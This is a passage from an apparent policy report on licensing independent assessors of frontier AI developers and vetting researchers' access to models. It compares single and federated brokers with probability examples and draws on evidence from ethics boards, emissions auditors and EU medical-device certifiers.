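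Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose to have a licensed private body certify them in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If the government revoked a body's licence, the developers it had certified would lose that protection. The first version of SB 813 was similar but offered a weaker legal benefit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose assessor lost its licence would only have to hire another one.

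Fathom makes a similar case for competition. It argues that a law shouldn't prescribe one testing method, because the technology changes too fast, and that competing assessors will improve their methods if the government can remove those whose work fails in practice.

### Developers may choose lenient assessors

Competition makes assessors better only if their customers want rigorous assessments. A developer might prefer an assessor that is cheap, quick and uncritical, and the assessor's income depends on keeping the developer happy.

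California forbids payment that depends on the result, the crudest form of this conflict. For licensed assessors, the FRONTIER Act leaves the matter to the conflict-of-interest regulations. It bans such payment only for a separate annual audit, in which an outsider checks whether a large developer follows its own published safety policy.

But suppose a developer pays an assessor $5 million a year, whatever the assessor writes in its reports. The developer still decides whether to hire it again. The July text doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict assessor with a more lenient one, or require it to explain the change. With only a handful of very large developers, an assessor known for strictness could quickly run out of customers.

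The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

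The FRONTIER Act includes something like the repeat readings, since the under secretary can order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The act doesn't include random assignment or a central fund, which would break the financial link between the assessor and the developer it judges. Congress could add both, and they would be fairly simple to run with so few developers. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

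Pollution is also much easier to measure than catastrophic risk. Supporters' main reply to the worry about leniency is that an assessor that approves a bad developer will lose its licence when the developer's models fail. But a failure may take years to appear. If weak safeguards give a model a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, a lenient assessor has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. The bill lets officials revoke a licence before any disaster if they find that a verified model's safeguards were inadequate, but they would need to look for such cases, for instance by ordering repeat assessments at random and after smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

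Unlike private assessors, access brokers serve researchers, who want their applications approved. A broker whose income depends on researchers' fees or on how many researchers it serves has a financial reason to be lenient. An accreditor could avoid part of this problem by paying brokers from a central fund for each application they review, whether or not they approve it.

### Designation may come too early

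The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before it became law. It called designation premature because methods for auditing AI are still developing and California hasn't decided which uses of AI need an outside check. A state designation could favour particular methods before anyone knows whether they work, and could lead customers and courts to trust an assessor more than its record justifies.

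The letter also complained that the bill set few minimum qualifications. The bill did not require applicants to have a certain amount of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised scheme or independent validation of their methods. The group wanted California to build on international standards and accreditation instead. It also feared that companies would buy unnecessary audits to look good in court.

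The group's members would rather not pay for audits, and it proposes instead that companies run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their AI themselves, which leaves out the independent check. But organisations without that financial interest share its concern about methods. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that defends digital rights, notes that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build.

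SB 813 addresses part of the objection by giving the agency more than a year to write its criteria and requiring it to review them regularly. The FRONTIER Act makes the use of obsolete methods a ground for revoking a licence. These provisions don't help if no reliable method exists yet. Waiting also has a downside, since assessors already work without a licence and the largest developers choose them as they like.

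The objection applies less to access brokers, because statistical agencies have done similar work for decades. Judging whether a project could help someone build a weapon is newer, and an accreditor would have to admit that its standard for that is provisional.

### Few assessors may qualify

Strict requirements would reduce the number of assessors. An assessor needs people who understand frontier models, most of whom learned their trade at the developers. It also needs enough money to offer them competitive salaries without depending on the AI industry. METR, an obvious candidate, would have to convince the under secretary that it is independent even though six of its staff have Anthropic laptops.

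The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire an assessor starts a year after the under secretary first licenses one that has the capacity to take on work. If no organisation qualifies, the duty never starts, and the largest developers continue without a licensed assessor. If only one qualifies, they all have to use it, and there is no competition to improve its methods. The under secretary would also hesitate to revoke its licence, and could not credibly threaten to, because no other assessor could take over its work and every developer would lose its assessor at once. The British regulator has repeatedly used extensions for Scottish data environments, which suggests how the under secretary might act.

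Security demands could shrink the pool of assessors further. If every developer barred its assessors from also working for a rival, a condition that companies have reportedly discussed for embedded evaluators, each developer would need its own team. The bill's requirement that security conditions be narrow might prevent this. Subcontracting would help too, since a small group that knows only about biological weapons could do that part of the work without running a whole assessment. Congress would at least learn from the Government Accountability Office's yearly report if the market was too small.

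### Government review instead

Some legislators would rather have the government do the assessing. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put their advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for its income, and the developer can't replace it.

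Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could act without waiting for a private assessor, though the bill doesn't set up a government review of models. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

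Government review would remove the conflict of interest but bring back the weaknesses of a single body. A government testing office would have to compete with developers for staff and could run short, as several American statistical agencies did. An administration could also use its testers against a company it dislikes. Private assessors spread these risks only if there are several of them.

The government would also need experts under a licensing system. Under the FRONTIER Act, its officials would have to judge every applicant's methods, settle disputes over redactions and decide whether a verified model had failed. The July text provides no money for this work, and the fees it imposes on large developers would pay only for keeping a register of those developers.

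## Wrong approvals and wrong refusals with one gate or several

Some simple arithmetic shows how much honest and dishonest applicants each gain when a federation lets them try a second broker.

### The formulas and an example

Let *a* be the probability that a broker approves a malicious applicant, and *b* the probability that it refuses a genuine one. Suppose that *k* brokers can each give access to the same models and make mistakes independently, and that refused applicants keep applying until one broker accepts them or all of them have refused.

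A malicious applicant gets in unless every broker refuses him, so the probability of a wrong approval is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. A genuine applicant stays out only if every broker wrongly refuses her, which has probability *b*^*k*. Adding brokers therefore makes wrong approvals more likely and wrong refusals less likely. If applicants instead need approval from all *k* brokers, the probability of a wrong approval falls to *a*^*k* and that of a wrong refusal rises to 1 − (1 − *b*)^*k*.

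Assume that *a* is 2 per cent, *b* is 20 per cent, and 10 of every 1,000 applicants are malicious. These numbers are invented because no access broker for frontier models has a track record to draw on. The last column of the table counts reviews if brokers assess each application one after another and stop once the outcome is certain.

| Who must approve | Genuine applicants admitted (of 990) | Malicious applicants admitted (of 10) | Reviews |
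|---|---|---|---|
| The only broker | 792 | 0.20 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 950 | 0.40 | 1,208 |
| Any one of three | 982 | 0.59 | 1,257 |
| Any one of four | 988 | 0.78 | 1,274 |
| Both of two | 634 | 0.004 | 1,792 |
| At least two of three | 887 | 0.012 | 2,317 |
| All three | 507 | 0.0001 | 2,426 |

These are averages, so 0.2 means that one malicious applicant gets in for every 5,000 people who apply.

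Three brokers admit 190 more genuine researchers than one does, and 0.39 more malicious ones, which is about 490 additional genuine researchers for each additional malicious one. A single broker is therefore better than three only if one wrong approval does more harm than losing about 490 genuine projects.

If a lost project is worth $100,000, 490 of them are worth $49 million. The single broker would be the better choice if each malicious applicant who got in had more than about a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, which is one of the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for a catastrophe. That chance seems too high for someone who can only send questions to a model under supervision. It is more plausible for someone with a helpful-only version and permission to fine-tune it.

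The break-even figure falls from about 4,900 to about 94 as the number of malicious applicants per 1,000 rises from one to 50.

Comparing one broker with three also leaves out the option of two. Adding a second broker admits 158 more genuine researchers and about 0.2 more malicious ones, a ratio of roughly 810 to 1. Adding a third admits only 32 more genuine researchers and about 0.2 more malicious ones, a ratio of 165 to 1. If a wrong approval does as much harm as the loss of 490 projects, two brokers are better than either one or three.

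### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two ways of organising decisions about projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower unit and then a higher unit approve it. In a polyarchy, the units decide separately and any one of them can approve a project. A federation that lets refused applicants try another provider is a polyarchy. A single broker with one stage of review is neither, but it becomes a hierarchy if a second office must confirm every approval.

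*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, which approve a project if enough members vote for it. If each of *n* reviewers independently approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least *m* of them approve is the sum, for *j* from *m* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*. For two approvals out of three, the chance is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which is 89.6 per cent for a genuine applicant with *p* = 0.8 and about 0.12 per cent for a malicious one with *p* = 0.02.

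A two-out-of-three rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the single broker, admitting 95 more genuine researchers and almost no malicious ones. It also beats the any-one-of-three rule if one wrong approval is worse than losing about 165 projects. It needs more than twice as many reviews as a single broker does, which matters if qualified reviewers are scarce. A single broker could use the rule as easily as a federation could, by having three of its own reviewers vote.

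Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of required approvals rises as the pool of projects gets worse. An access scheme with many malicious applicants should therefore require more approvals than one with few. Sah and Stiglitz also show that committees, in which every member reviews every project, are less attractive when reviews are costly, but decide faster because members work at the same time.

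Their results rest on assumptions that may not hold for access brokers. One is that all reviewers are equally able. Another is that each project in the polyarchy first arrives at a random unit, whereas researchers would choose where to apply. Reviewers' error rates are also assumed to stay the same however the organisation is built, which is reasonable for honest reviewers who can only pass on a yes or a no, but not for brokers that want to attract applicants.

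### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, arrive at the same formula for wrong approvals by a different route. They consider a group in which any member can act alone on something that affects everybody. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and sprays. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic member decides for the group even if all the members want what is best for everyone.

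In the model, each member of a group estimates the value of a plan with a random error. If the plan's true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a lone decision-maker wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. In a group of four, the chance that at least one member goes ahead is about half.

Members who know about the curse can correct for it by requiring stronger evidence before they act. In a version of the model where the true values of plans also vary, a lone decision-maker should go ahead with any plan whose estimated value is above zero. If there are two decision-makers, each should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and if there are four, each should require a full standard deviation.

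An accreditor could do the same by raising the pass mark as it approves more brokers. Suppose brokers score their applicants, and the scores of genuine and malicious applicants follow two bell curves of equal width. To keep their combined rate of wrong approvals at 2 per cent, three brokers would each have to cut their rate to 0.67 per cent. Each would then refuse about 34 per cent of genuine applicants, but together they would still admit about 952 of them, compared with 792 for the single broker, without letting in more malicious ones.

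The gain comes from the extra reviews, because three independent opinions give more information than one. A single broker could get much of that gain by letting refused applicants appeal to people who had no part in the first decision. If the appeal panel made mistakes at the same rates as the first reviewers, but independently of them, one broker with appeals would produce the same figures as two brokers without appeals.

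The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a plan. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where five countries each have a veto. Marta Ruiz could face a similar problem even under a single national broker, if her university, the broker and the developer all had to agree. If each wrongly refused 20 per cent of genuine applicants, only 507 of the 990 would get access.

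National brokers can recreate the first form of the curse between countries. Suppose 27 countries each had a single broker, and a developer had to accept the approval of any of them. An applicant who could apply everywhere would face 27 gates. If each gate had an independent 2 per cent chance of approving a malicious applicant, the probability that at least one would do so is about 42 per cent. Residence rules would prevent much of this, but they would also keep out honest foreigners.

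Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much progress came from people who acted against the judgement of their contemporaries, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answer that the successes may be easier to remember, and that the unilateralist's curse may have been useful where institutions were too hostile to independent action. The second answer matters for access to AI models. A broker that admits an attacker will probably face public blame, while few people hear about the good project it refused, so brokers may be too cautious. If so, giving applicants a few extra chances would correct that bias.

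The model applies less well where people can undo a decision. A broker can suspend a researcher, as Ruiz's did within hours, so a wrong approval may do little damage if somebody notices it in time, although nobody can take back activations once they are stolen.

### When brokers make the same mistakes

The formulas assume that brokers err independently, which is unlikely because the brokers would read the same application under the same standard and perhaps call the same referees.

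Suppose that half of each broker's mistakes are shared by all of them. One genuine applicant in ten has such an unusual career that every broker refuses her, and one malicious applicant in a hundred has such good forged papers that every broker admits him. The other mistakes are independent, and each broker still wrongly admits 2 per cent of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 20 per cent of genuine ones. Three brokers would then admit, on average, 890 genuine applicants and 0.40 malicious ones. The increases in genuine and malicious admissions over a single broker are both about half what they were when all mistakes were independent, so the break-even figure rises only from about 490 to about 500.

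The figure changes a lot if all brokers share only one kind of mistake. If they share only wrong refusals, perhaps because the standard itself is too strict about people without a university post, it falls to about 250. If they share only wrong approvals, it rises to about 970. The first case seems to me the more likely model of a shared rulebook, since a dishonest applicant can change his story after each refusal.

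If all the brokers in a federation applied the standard identically, they would all make the same mistakes, and applying to a second broker would be pointless. The more consistent an accreditor makes its brokers, the less a second application helps. The next section covers how much reviewers disagree in practice.

### Who applies again

Genuine researchers may not try every broker, because a refusal can delay their work by months, and a postdoc on a two-year contract may switch to an open model instead. Malicious applicants have more reason to persist. The table still covers three independent brokers, under the assumption that malicious applicants try all three.

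| Chance that a refused genuine applicant tries the next broker | Genuine applicants admitted | Break-even cost of a wrong approval, in lost projects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 982 | 490 |
| 50% | 879 | 220 |
| 25% | 834 | 107 |
| 0% | 792 | None: the single broker is always better |

Some attackers have the means to try many times to get access to a frontier model. Some companies copy rivals' models by distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to its model Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned, according to The Hacker News (2026). Brokers would face far fewer attempts, because passing a check of one's employer and publications is much harder than opening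 a customer account.

A single broker also faces repeat applicants. Someone who applied under ten false identities, with an independent 2 per cent chance of approval each time, would have about an 18 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Unlike several separate providers, though, the broker would hold all ten files and might notice that they resemble each other.

The clearest test of applicant shopping comes from medical research. In the United States, institutional review boards must approve many experiments on people, and some of these boards are private organisations that review other companies' studies. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office invented a medical device, a company and a researcher with a forged licence. They chose three private boards for their light initial paperwork and sent each the same trial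 plan.

One board approved the plan unanimously after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The board had not checked the false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device, which a search of the agency's public database would have exposed. The other two boards rejected the plan. A member of one called it the riskiest thing they had seen on that board, and an employee of the other called it "junk".

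Three boards are too few to estimate an error rate, and the investigators chose them the way a dishonest applicant would. The test therefore gives a good idea of what a determined applicant can find, but not of how the average board performs. Kutz said that meetings or site visits, which the test did not include, would have exposed the fraud.

The investigators also tested the overseer, the health department. They set up a fake review board with a mailbox for an address and advertised "Fast Approval!" The department registered the board, and a real company asked the board to approve a new site for trials of invasive surgery. The department also approved the fake device company's formal promise to follow the ethics rules, although the company had named the fake board as its reviewer. By law the department should have considered whether the board was adequate, but the official in charge said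 his office would need more staff to do so. If an accreditor doesn't inspect its brokers, a federation could likewise admit brokers set up only to approve requests.

Within weeks of the hearing, Coast IRB, the real board that approved the device, agreed to stop reviewing new studies under the FDA's authority (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*). So the FDA could act against a careless board once someone else had caught it.

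### Brokers that compete for applicants

Brokers may also change their error rates to attract applicants. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) studied owners who choose which certifier will judge their idea or product. A tough certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users. Owners of the most attractive products can use a friendly certifier, because users will want the product anyway.

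Consistent with this theory, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that sponsors with better technical standards tended to take them to organisations that were friendlier to sponsors. An accreditor therefore shouldn't assume that researchers who choose a lenient broker have something to hide, since a well-known scientist with a strong project may just want to avoid paperwork.

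If developers in a federation must honour every accredited broker's decision, however, a strict broker's approval would get applicants no more than a lenient one's. That would remove the incentive that keeps some certifiers strict in Lerner and Tirole's model. Developers could restore it by giving deeper access to researchers approved by brokers they trust, but they would then regain some control over which researchers get access.

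Theoretical work cited in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) suggests that a monopoly can produce less corruption than two competitors when customers want lenient treatment. Bennett et al. examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars, and facilities were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. This is an association in a trade where price competition was often restricted, but brokers that compete for researchers at a fixed fee would be in a similar position.

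Suppose that competition leads each of the three brokers to wrongly approve 5 per cent of malicious applicants instead of 2, and to wrongly refuse 10 per cent of genuine ones instead of 20. Together they would admit 989 genuine applicants and 1.4 malicious ones. The break-even figure, measured against a single broker that kept its original standard, would fall from 490 to about 160. Paying brokers a flat fee for each review would solve only part of the problem, because a broker would still want enough applications to stay in business.

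### One broker for each applicant

The accreditor can stop applicants from shopping among brokers by assigning each applicant to one broker. If the brokers are equally good, the results are the same as with a single broker, with 792 genuine applicants and 0.2 malicious ones approved. The EU's rules on platform data already work this way, because the platform's location determines which regulator decides.

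Bostrom and colleagues discuss an arbitrary rule of this kind, under which only the tallest member of a group may decide. It removes the bias towards action, and in their simulations it does nearly as well as more complicated methods. But nothing corrects the tallest member's mistakes, and the same would be true of an assigned broker.

Assignment also matters when brokers differ in quality. If three brokers wrongly approve 1, 1 and 4 per cent of malicious applicants, the average is still 2 per cent, and random assignment would let in an expected 0.2 of the ten. If applicants could instead choose their one broker, the malicious ones would go to the weakest and an expected 0.4 would get in. A ban on second applications is therefore not enough if people can find out which broker is weakest. Assigning brokers by university is easier to arrange than a random draw, but an attacker could look for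 a post at a university with a weak broker.

Random assignment could send Ruiz's request to a broker that knew nothing about activations. An accreditor could instead draw at random from the brokers qualified in her field, as long as there were several.

### A shared register of refusals

Brokers could instead record their refusals in a register that all of them can read. The effect on the figures depends on how they use an entry. If one refusal binds every broker, the first broker's decision is final and the figures are again 792 and 0.2. If refusals are only advisory, later brokers can look harder at people who already have one.

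A first refusal is weak evidence that an applicant is malicious. In the example, a broker refuses 198 genuine applicants and 9.8 malicious ones in its first round.

| Refusals in a row | Genuine applicants with this record | Malicious applicants with this record | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 198 | 9.8 | 5% |
| Two | 40 | 9.6 | 20% |
| Three | 8 | 9.4 | 54% |

A binding register would therefore exclude about twenty genuine researchers for every malicious one. A third refusal is much stronger evidence, if the brokers decided independently.

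Suppose instead that brokers treat an earlier refusal on the register as a warning and apply a stricter test, which wrongly approves 0.5 per cent of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 40 per cent of genuine ones. Three brokers would then admit 958 genuine applicants and 0.30 malicious ones, and the break-even figure against the single broker would rise to about 1,700. A simpler rule that allows only two applications would admit 950 and 0.40. Both improve on the single broker unless a wrong approval is extremely harmful, but the warning works this well only if later brokers judge applicants independently. If they copy the first refusal, the register is in effect binding.

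Brokers probably wouldn't keep such a register voluntarily. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) explains that certifiers competing for clients hide their refusals because publishing them would drive clients away. Scientific journals usually keep rejections quiet, and authors work their way down from the best journal to one that accepts the paper. In the model, a certifier's audit always gives the same result, so refused clients move on to a lower standard rather than hope for a luckier verdict. Brokers would have the same reason for secrecy even if their reviews were less consistent, so the accreditor would have to make reporting compulsory.

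AI developers have begun to share some information about attackers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers threats, including potential threat actors, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet said they would use the forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to steal their technology, according to FDD (2026). This is the closest thing in AI to a shared register, but it covers attacks on developers and doesn't record which researchers were refused access.

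A wrong entry in the register does the most harm when refusals are binding, because a clerk who confuses two people with the same name would shut a researcher out everywhere. If a binding register wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine applicants, and the three brokers otherwise decide as if there were no register, the number of genuine researchers who never get in rises from about 8 to about 18. If the register only warns, an applicant with a wrong entry faces the stricter test from the start, which doubles her chance of three refusals from 3.2 to 6.4 per cent.

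An entry can also be accurate and still mislead. If the register contained Ruiz's suspension but not the appeal panel's finding that supported her explanation, a broker in Paris would have good reason to refuse her next project. Each entry would need to include a reason, the result of any appeal and an expiry date, and to distinguish suspected dishonesty from refusal on scientific grounds. Ruiz would also need a way to see her entry and have it corrected. In a federation, the accreditor would handle these requests, because one broker has no authority over another's entries.

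## Consistency of vetting

Vetting is consistent when researchers with similar records and similar projects get the same decision, whichever broker reads their applications. The conditions of access should match too. If one broker gave Marta Ruiz activations from six layers of a model and another would have given her every layer, their vetting would be inconsistent even though both would have approved her.

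A broker can be consistent without being accurate, meaning that it makes the right decisions. A single broker that refused everyone without a university post would be consistent but would turn away good researchers at nonprofits. Several accurate brokers would nearly always agree, because when two brokers disagree about the same application, at least one of them is wrong, unless the case is so close that either answer is defensible.

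A tester can measure consistency by sending the same application to several reviewers and comparing their decisions. The tester doesn't need to know which decision is right. Some agreement comes from chance, since two brokers that each approved 80 per cent of applicants by lottery would agree on about 68 per cent of them. Nobody seems to have tested access brokers for AI models this way, but researchers have tested the ethics boards that must approve experiments on people.

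### One application, many ethics boards

*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes one of the most realistic tests, in which twelve British committees received an identical application without their members knowing that other committees had it too. The trial would compare stopping premature babies' milk for some hours during a blood transfusion with continuing to feed them. Both practices are common in hospitals, and nobody knows which is safer. The contentious part was consent, because babies would join the trial unless their parents opted out.

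Nine committees approved the trial and three refused it, all three because of the opt-out. Six of the nine committees that had raised concerns about the opt-out still approved the trial. The committees agreed much more on other issues. None objected to the use of electronic patient records, and the one that wanted a longer information sheet gave way.

The committees also differed in how much work they required of the researchers. Eleven asked them to amend one to seven documents. The written replies ranged from 164 words for one committee to 5,227 for another. The final decision came 4 to 33 working days after the meeting.

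England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 committees, runs similar tests itself. It has about twenty committees review a real application that already has a decision. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses two of these exercises. In both, most committees gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or answers before they would approve the application.

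| Study under review | Committees | Decisions | Chance that two of them, picked at random, disagree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies during transfusions | 12 | 9 approved, 3 refused | 41% | Gale and colleagues |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 refused | 51% | Trace and Kolstoe |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a bed with their parents | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 refused | 39% | Trace and Kolstoe |

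The reasons varied more than the verdicts. The committees that reviewed the herbal medicine study raised 130 different points, but only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe calculated that such common points made up, on average, 23 per cent of a committee's points for the herbal medicine study, 35 per cent for the sleep boxes and 32 per cent for the feeding trial. They could not tell from the minutes why similar discussions had ended in different verdicts.

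The figures from the Authority's own exercises probably overstate disagreement, because the committees knew they were being tested and could not question the researchers, which often settles a doubt. Gale's team could answer questions, but only 27 of the 88 committees that the Authority invited were willing to take part, and they may not be typical. No committee reviewed the same application twice, so the tests can't show how often a committee would reach a different decision the second time.

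They are still some evidence against the premise that one body treats applicants more alike than several do. The English committees belong to one service and use the same procedures and ten-topic review form. A national access broker that handled thousands of applications would also need many panels, and sharing an employer would not by itself make them agree.

American institutional review boards belong to separate institutions. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one study on improving health care through 14 boards. Twelve used a fast procedure and two discussed the study at a full meeting. Eleven sites had to document participants' consent and three did not. The boards took an average of 14 days to approve the study, but the local researchers had taken an average of 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues think unclear definitions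 and differing readings of the regulations may explain much of the time before submission. Inconsistent rules may therefore delay applications before they reach a board.

### One board for each study

The United States has tried to solve the problem by having one board decide for all the sites in a study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, announced this policy in 2016 for most of the multi-site studies it funds, and it took effect in January 2018. The Common Rule, the ethics regulation that most federal agencies share, followed in January 2020, according to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*. eCFR's *§ 745.114 Cooperative Research* now requires US institutions that work together on a study under the Common Rule to rely on one board for the American part of it. The funding agency names the board or accepts the one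 that the lead institution proposes.

Hospitals and universities had to agree to accept each other's review decisions. A standard agreement called SMART IRB lets them do this without negotiating a new contract each time, and more than 1,080 institutions had signed it by March 2023, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*.

Under the policy, hospitals' ethics boards can no longer give patients in the same trial different consent forms. *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* found no ethical justification for such differences. But the policy did not create a national ethics board, so two similar trials can still go to different boards and get different decisions. The equivalent for frontier models would be mutual recognition, in which one broker vets Ruiz and every developer and enclave accepts its decision.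 She would fill in fewer forms, but another broker might still have refused her.

#### Little evidence on time, cost and quality

Before the single-board requirement, researchers had good reason to complain about delays. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites an estimate that applying to many boards delayed one national study by six to eight months. It is much less clear whether using a single board has removed such delays. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) quotes Molly Klote, who until July 2025 ran the federal office that oversees research on people, as saying that "no one has collected data" on whether the requirement works. She had arranged for a new member of staff to organise experiments on it, possibly including randomised trials, but lost her job after six months.

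Klote had earlier helped to run research at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which granted several waivers of the single-board rule. Some universities could not serve as the reviewing board because their computer systems did not meet federal security standards, so the department could not send them data. Access brokers could face the same obstacle if one broker's enclave failed another country's security rules.

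A network that reviews multi-site trials reported similar trouble in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*. Researchers and institutions remained confused about the process, planners had given too little attention to its true cost, and evaluators had judged it only by its efficiency. Teams with previous experience of the process did better. The move to a single board may therefore look worse in its first years than it will later, but we can't tell how much it will improve without figures on cost or the quality of decisions.

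The FDA has not made a single review board compulsory for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates. It proposed a rule in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) and had expected to finish it in January 2026. In July 2026 the rule was still only a potential rulemaking, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). The underlying roadmap, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), estimates that ethics approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months before a trial enrols its first patient. The estimate doesn't separate the time for ethics approval from the time for contract negotiations.

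WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes* predicts that, under the FDA's proposal, institutions will have to use the board that the trial's sponsor chooses or stay out of the trial. WCG sells ethics reviews and would probably gain business from the rule. If the prediction is right, a sponsor could choose a lenient board, whose decision would apply at every site. The Common Rule makes this harder because the funding agency has the final say over which board is used.

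### Europe's certifiers of medical devices

A European company that wants to sell a hip replacement must first get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess medical devices. The company chooses and pays the notified body, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. In the United States, the FDA itself assesses whether a company may market a device (Cohen 2012, *Notified bodies*). The European system is a large, working example of an accredited federation whose members must honour each other's approvals.

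The worst known failure of Europe's notified-body system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. PIP hid the silicone from TÜV Rheinland's inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. France took the implants off the market in 2010. The FDA had rejected PIP's implant, according to BMJ (2012).

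The scandal is mainly evidence about the accuracy of certification, although it is often used as an argument against having many certifiers. Another notified body that announced its visits would probably have missed the fraud too. If the European certifiers had been perfectly consistent, they would all have approved the implant.

#### The fictitious hip

A test in 2012 came closer to measuring how far certifiers differ. Reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented an all-metal hip replacement based on a device that its maker had recalled worldwide. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reports that they presented it to 14 of the 78 notified bodies, in five countries, and asked for quotations. Their file openly reported test results with potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, according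 to Medindia's *Joint Study Finds EU Agencies Responsible for Safety of Medical Devices*.

Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip implant, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one body said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and its fee depended on whether the device passed. Two notified bodies in Turkey offered to loosen their requirements to speed up the process.

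SGS, another certifier the reporters approached, said its technical review would have found the fault, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The Czech body said it had complied with the law. SGS has a point. The reporters collected offers and early opinions but never went through a complete review, so their test can't provide an error rate for notified bodies. It does show that an applicant with a dangerous product could find out with little effort which certifiers were likely to approve it. Attackers could do the same with a federation of access brokers if brokers discussed applications informally beforehand.

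#### Joint inspections and the shortage of certifiers

National authorities used to inspect their countries' notified bodies on their own. From 2013 the European Commission required them to admit experts from the Commission and other member states, so that a country could no longer be lenient with its own certifiers unobserved. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation kept the joint inspections, tightened the standards, and required every notified body to reapply.

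The number of certifiers fell from 78 in 2012 to about 50 under the old rules by the time Medtech Insight's *New German Notified Body Designated Under EU's MDR* counted 26 under the new ones. Only 18 had qualified under the new rules by 2020, and 50 had by 2024, according to *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) from Team-NB, the certifiers' own association. By February 2026 there were 53, of which 52 could certify devices under the 2017 regulation and one could certify only laboratory tests, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

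The number of bodies also fell because some merged or gave up the business, and British bodies left the EU system with Brexit. The shortage in 2020 was less severe than the number suggests, because certificates issued under the old rules remained valid for years. But too few bodies were ready when thousands of manufacturers needed new certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for others.

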